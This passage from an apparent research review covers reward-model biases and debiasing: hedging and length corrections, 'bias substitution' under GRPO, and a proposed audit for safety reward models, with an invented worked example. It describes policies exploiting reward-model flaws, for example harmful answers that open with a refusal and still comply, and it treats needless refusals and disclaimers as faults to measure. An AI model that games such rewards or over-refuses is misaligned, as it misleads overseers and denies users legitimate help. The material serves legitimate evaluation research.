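To find the direction for hedging, for example, the researchers collected identical answers with and without "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They averaged the representations of each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1, giving a direction p. For a text with representation h, the correction is

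h′ = h − α(p · h)p,

where α is usually 1. If the score is u · h, the correction changes it by −α(p · h)(u · p). Suppose p · h is 3 for a hedged answer and 1 for a direct one, and u · p is −0.5. The hedge was costing the answer one point, and the correction restores it.

Fein and colleagues examined five reward models, four of them near the state of the art and one an older model based on DeBERTa. They found five biases, mostly using questions with known answers:

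| Bias | What the models did | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured long answers; newer ones penalised them, sometimes ranking a short wrong answer above a long correct one | Reduced the bias |
| Uncertainty | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer contained a hedge | Reduced the bias |
| Position | Results varied by 2% to 28% with the position of the correct option | Reduced the bias in three models |
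| Sycophancy | Models favoured a user's wrong suggestion for 24% to 63% of questions they otherwise got right | Could not reduce wrong agreement without costs such as less correct agreement |
| Model style | Scores correlated with how typical a text was of particular language models | The researchers expect a simple correction to fail |

The newer models' bias against long answers suggests that their developers overcorrected. The style bias is especially relevant to model-generated pairs. Its correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, which fits Verhoeven and colleagues' finding that reward models use a response's source as a cue.

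Combining the length, uncertainty and position corrections lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The benchmark includes safety, but the researchers didn't target any safety bias and reported safety mainly as part of the average. They also had to name each bias and supply examples of it.

Refusal wording could behave more like sycophancy than like length, because it often accompanies a property that the reward model should use. A direction calculated from ordinary refusals and harmful answers would reflect both wording and harmfulness, so removing it could damage the model's ability to recognise harm. The four-response design gives cleaner examples because a developer can average the difference between refusing and compliant responses with the same content. A similar repair, masking components in guard models, preserved most of those models' ability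 to recognise refusals.

### When one bias replaces another

Any of these methods could make the bias it targets disappear from a test while the policy learns to exploit a different one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* with a simple length penalty. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, using one of the strong Skywork reward models, and subtracted λ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They did four runs each with λ set to 0, 4 and 8.

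As the penalty increased, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became less predictive of whether an answer was correct. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

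Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models already favour confident answers. This is plausible, but the rise in confidence was small compared with the loss of accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left the policy less room to work out the facts. The experiment clearly shows that penalising length made the answers worse in other ways, but it is weaker evidence that a shift towards confidence was the reason.

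The second test examined a published correction that subtracts the general trend between score and length. Across five reward models, it reduced the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on AlpacaEval. That figure pools responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, all four strong reward models tended to score shorter responses higher after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

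The correction made within-prompt length bias worse in three of four strong reward models, but it did not make the selected responses worse for all three. The length-adjusted win rate of the selected responses fell below its original level for two reward models and rose for two others. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points for one model.

The researchers also prove that no measure calculated only on a fixed set of test responses can rule out such failures in general, even if it includes the true quality of each response. In their example, the score is the sum of length, another superficial feature and true quality, and the correction removes length. The three are uncorrelated in the test responses, so the correction looks perfect. If length and quality have a correlation of ρ in the starting policy's responses, the correction changes the trained policy's average quality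 by

−ρ / β,

where β is the weight of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. With β = 1, quality rises by 0.5 if ρ is −0.5 and falls by 0.5 if ρ is 0.5. The same correction can therefore help one policy and harm another.

The proof depends on the test responses differing from the starting policy's own. Its broad definition of substitution counts any change in another superficial feature, including a decrease. A policy whose responses became shorter and less flattering would meet the definition if their quality stayed the same.

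The published results for the four methods address only part of this objection. RRM and PRISM improved the quality of trained policies, and mechanistic reward shaping improved the length-adjusted win rate under best-of-N selection for four of five reward models. All three papers report the resulting length or length bias, but not changes in confidence or sycophancy in the policy's responses. The main tests of DynaCF used only reward-model benchmarks. None of the policy tests used safety prompts.

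A convincing reply would start with one policy and compare the results of using the original and corrected reward models, either to train it or to select among its responses. It would have to show that true quality improved and other superficial features did not get worse. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with a starting policy from a different model family. They also recommend reporting how much a correction changes the spread of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect on training as halving β. For a safety reward model, true quality would mean less harm, as judged by people who ignore refusal wording, and the other features would include needless refusals and unwarranted disclaimers.

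## A test procedure for a safety reward model

The procedure proposed below uses partial-input baselines, contrast sets and filtering together on one safety reward model, which nobody appears to have done before. It requires the reward model, its training pairs and enough computing power to retrain it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took similar steps for length, jargon and three other features. They tested edited pairs, looked for the cause by counting features in the training data, then retrained and tested again. Retraining cut the average gap between how often reward models and people preferred the edited response from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. They did not study refusals or run baselines with the content hidden.

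### The order of the steps

The cheapest steps come first, and their results help the developer design the later ones.

1. Count cues by label. In each harm category, count the pairs in which only the chosen response, only the rejected one, both or neither has a refusal cue, a disclaimer, a list and so on. This shows which known cues predict the label.
2. Train baselines that hide content, such as one that receives only length and one that receives responses with their content words masked. These can reveal that the pairs contain cues missing from the developer's list.
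3. Hold out a generator. Train the masked baseline without one generator's pairs and test it on those pairs. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the cues are habits of particular generators, which matters because Fein and colleagues found that reward models favour or penalise some models' writing styles. A small drop means that switching generators will not remove the cues.
4. Score the two-by-two contrast set, which crosses harmless or harmful content with a refusing or compliant manner. The earlier steps test only the data, while this one shows whether the reward model relies on a cue.
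5. Retrain on filtered or rebalanced pairs and score the contrast set again. This shows whether the fault would have arisen without the imbalance in the data.

Only the last step tests what causes a failure. A reward model that fails the contrast set may have learned the cue from its safety pairs, inherited the preference from its underlying language model, or learned it from helpfulness data. Feng and colleagues' comparison of guard models left a similar question open.

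Retraining needs a control model trained on the same number of pairs with the original imbalance. Without it, a smaller or altered dataset could explain any change in the model's behavior. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) reports significant improvements after adding three extra versions of each pair to the training data, with randomly chosen prefixes such as ones about gender. This is good evidence that the remedy works but weaker evidence about the cause, because the procedure also enlarged the dataset.

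### Edits and neutral controls

The developer gives the harmful compliant response a refusing opening and measures how often the ranking flips. As a control, they replace the original opening with another compliant one of the same length. Flips after this neutral edit show how often the ranking changes for reasons unrelated to refusal. If the developer tries three refusals and counts a flip when any of them works, the neutral edit also needs three versions.

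Fragments of a refusal are also worth testing. When Feng and colleagues added "fulfill your request" to harmful responses, none of WildGuard's verdicts flipped. Adding "I cannot" flipped 4.6%, and adding the complete refusal sentence flipped 21.4%. WildGuard therefore responded more to the whole refusal than to these fragments.

An edit can also turn a wrong ranking into a right one. *perturber* (2026) describes an edit to multiple-choice questions that barely changed any model's accuracy, although about fifty of each model's answers changed. The developer should count changes in each direction separately. Below, a flip means a change from right to wrong, and the flip rate is the share of all groups with a flip.

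Simple checks can discard failed edits before people review the rest. For DynaCF, Liu and colleagues reject edits that are empty or identical to the original and, for mathematics and code, edits that lose a number. The number check would also suit safety responses, because changing a dose can change how harmful a response is. Edits that remove something may need closer review than edits that add something. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), GPT-5-mini rated direct rewrites 9.4 out of 10 on average for additions but 8.0 for removals.

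### Confidence intervals

The usual 95% interval for a flip rate p measured on n groups is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). This works badly when flips are rare. WildGuard's failure rate with neutral sentences was 2 out of 282, or 0.7%, which gives an interval from −0.3% to 1.7%. With no flips at all, the interval has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Bayesian or Wilson intervals for small test sets. The Wilson interval is

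[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For 2 flips out of 282, the 95% Wilson interval for the flip rate runs from 0.2% to 2.5%. For no flips in 50 groups, it still extends to 7%, so a perfect result on a small contrast set is only weak evidence that the true flip rate is low.

These formulas assume that groups are independent, but groups built from the same prompt are not, and neither are several wordings of one edit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives standard errors that account for such clusters. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, they were three times as large as the ordinary ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases. The simplest solution for a contrast set is to write one group per prompt.

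Testing many cues also produces false alarms, which Holm's correction limits. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten cues, the smallest must be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one fails. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies this correction to every comparison.

### How many groups to write

Two reward models often fail on the same groups, so the developer should compare them group by group. McNemar's test uses only the groups where the models differ. If b groups flip only for one model and c only for the other,

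χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. For small samples, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend a variant called the mid-p test. They advise against the traditional exact test because it misses too many real differences.

The number of groups needed depends on the difference to detect, d, and on ψ, the share of groups that flip for exactly one model. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, a methods paper from psychology, gives a formula for a one-sided test. Adapted to a two-sided test at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it is

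n = [1.96ψ + 0.84√(ψ² − d²)]² / (ψd²).

For a 5-point difference and ψ = 0.15, this gives

n = [0.294 + 0.119]² / (0.15 × 0.0025) = 455 groups.

The test needs 290 groups if ψ is 0.10 and 616 if it is 0.20. A developer who doesn't know ψ can use the limits given in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*. The lower limit is d. The upper limit is p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂, which applies when the two models' flips are unrelated. For expected flip rates of 10% and 15%, the upper limit is 0.22, which requires 680 groups. With three edits per group and one to three minutes per edit, writing the edits for 680 groups would take 34 to 102 hours.

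A test set that is too small can also exaggerate the difference between two models. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) simulated comparisons between two models that differed in accuracy by 2 percentage points and disagreed on 10% of examples. With 500 examples, the difference was statistically significant only about 25% of the time, and the significant results overstated it by a factor of 1.9 on average. With 2,000 examples, it was significant almost 80% of the time.

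### Score margins and best-of-N

As the earlier GRPO example showed, a preference too small to cause many flips can still affect training. The policy that maximises the usual training objective, as Lamparth and colleagues write it, is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

If two responses differ only in manner and their scores differ by m, full optimisation multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by exp(m/β). With m = 1 and β = 0.5, that is a factor of 7.4. The developer should therefore report the average harm and manner effects, with intervals, alongside the flip rates. The ratio of the two effects is also useful for comparing reward models, which score on different scales.

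A contrast set also contains only responses that someone chose to write. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses to harmful requests apologise and then comply. The chance that at least one such response appears is about 4% with 4 samples and 47% with 64. A reward model that overrates apologies may then pick it. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* that a larger N can amplify errors in the score.

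The developer should have human reviewers compare the harmfulness of selected responses at several values of N, ignoring refusal wording. The developer should also edit the selected responses in the same way as the contrast set, because the reward model's mistakes are most likely to matter on these responses.

Ordinary benchmarks predict best-of-N results fairly well in subjects other than safety. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that, across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with average performance on seven tasks. The tasks covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual questions, and none measured harm.

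### An invented audit

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer has a reward model and the 20,000 response pairs used to train it, which come from three generators.

Of the 20,000 pairs, 15,000 have a refusal cue in only the chosen response, 600 in only the rejected response, 1,800 in both and 2,600 in neither. Picking the response with the cue, and guessing when both or neither have it, would rank 86% of pairs correctly.

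The length baseline reaches 58% and the masked baseline 88%. The masked baseline still reaches 62% on pairs where both responses have a refusal cue or neither does, so there must be other cues. The developer reads some of these pairs and notices more disclaimers in the chosen responses. The masked baseline averages 84% when each generator is held out in turn, so most of the cues are common to all three.

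People then write 680 contrast groups, one per prompt. The reward model ranks the harmless compliant response above the harmful compliant one in 646 groups (95%), but it also relies heavily on refusal cues. A refusing opening flips the ranking in 204 groups, or 30.0% (95% interval 26.7% to 33.5%), while a neutral edit flips it in 14, or 2.1% (1.2% to 3.4%). The average harm effect is 1.1 and the average manner effect is 0.8.

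For the last step, the developer builds two training sets of 5,600 pairs. Both contain the 4,400 pairs in which the refusal cue is tied. The balanced set adds the 600 pairs where only the rejected response has the cue, after people have checked their labels, and 600 of the 15,000 where only the chosen one does. The control set instead adds 46 and 1,154 of these pairs, which preserves the original ratio. The developer trains three models on each set, and the table gives the results for the middle run:

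| | Control set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Flips after a refusing opening | 190 of 680 (27.9%) | 61 of 680 (9.0%) |
| Flips after a neutral edit | 15 of 680 (2.2%) | 18 of 680 (2.6%) |
| Average harm effect | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Average manner effect | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Harmful responses picked by best-of-64 | 56 of 400 (14%) | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Unneeded disclaimers picked by best-of-64 on harmless prompts | 40 of 400 (10%) | 68 of 400 (17%) |

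A refusing opening flips 142 groups for the control model but not the balanced one, and 13 groups for the balanced model but not the control. McNemar's test gives χ² = (142 − 13)²/155 = 107, far above the 5% critical value of 3.84. The control model's flip rate is 19.0 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 15.7 to 22.3. After subtracting the neutral flips, the excess is 175 groups for the control model and 43 for the balanced one, a reduction of about three-quarters.

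The imbalance in the pairs caused most of the fault, but the balanced model is not ready to train a policy. Refusals still cause more flips than neutral edits, and the responses it selects contain more unneeded disclaimers. The developer should rewrite some of the 14,400 discarded pairs so that harmful responses also contain refusals, balance the disclaimers, and repeat the last two steps.

### Choosing what to do

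The developer could call a set of pairs leaky if a content-hiding baseline ranks more than 55% of them correctly. The reward model would count as cue-reliant if the percentage of groups flipped by a cue is at least 5 points higher than the percentage flipped by a neutral edit. Both results should also be statistically significant. These limits are somewhat arbitrary, so the developer should fix them before running the tests.

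| | Cue-reliant model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky pairs | Rebalance or rewrite the pairs, retrain with a control, and test again | Keep the model, but do not treat accuracy on similar pairs as evidence that it recognises harm; repair the pairs before training another model |
| Clean pairs | Look for cues that work only in combination with the prompt, then test the underlying language model and any other training data; if the cause remains unclear, correct the finished model | Use the model for a small policy-training run, and check harm, needless refusals and style in the results |

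A model can be robust even when the pairs are leaky, as Srikanth and Rudinger's experiments on natural language inference showed. Filtering out leaky pairs immediately could remove useful examples without fixing any fault in the current model.

### What the procedure cannot find

A contrast set tests only the cues that someone thought to edit. The masked baseline can show that other cues exist but not which ones, and it misses any that depend on content words. Automated searches for wrongly scored responses, such as REFORM, can suggest more cues to edit.

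The procedure also takes the definition of harm as given. If the people who labelled the training pairs and the people who label the contrast set share a mistaken rule, such as accepting any medical advice with a disclaimer, a reward model that follows the rule will pass. When reviewers disagree about a group, the developer should report that group separately, because neither ranking is clearly an error.

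Some faults in a reward model appear only after it is used to train a policy. Best-of-64 can select only from responses the policy already writes, whereas reinforcement learning can make very rare responses common. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy under PPO. Testing trained policies helps, but in their view it can at best certify "no substitution within the measured panel" of features. Averages can hide changes even in those features. For example, average length stays the same if training makes half of the responses longer and the other half shorter by the same amount.
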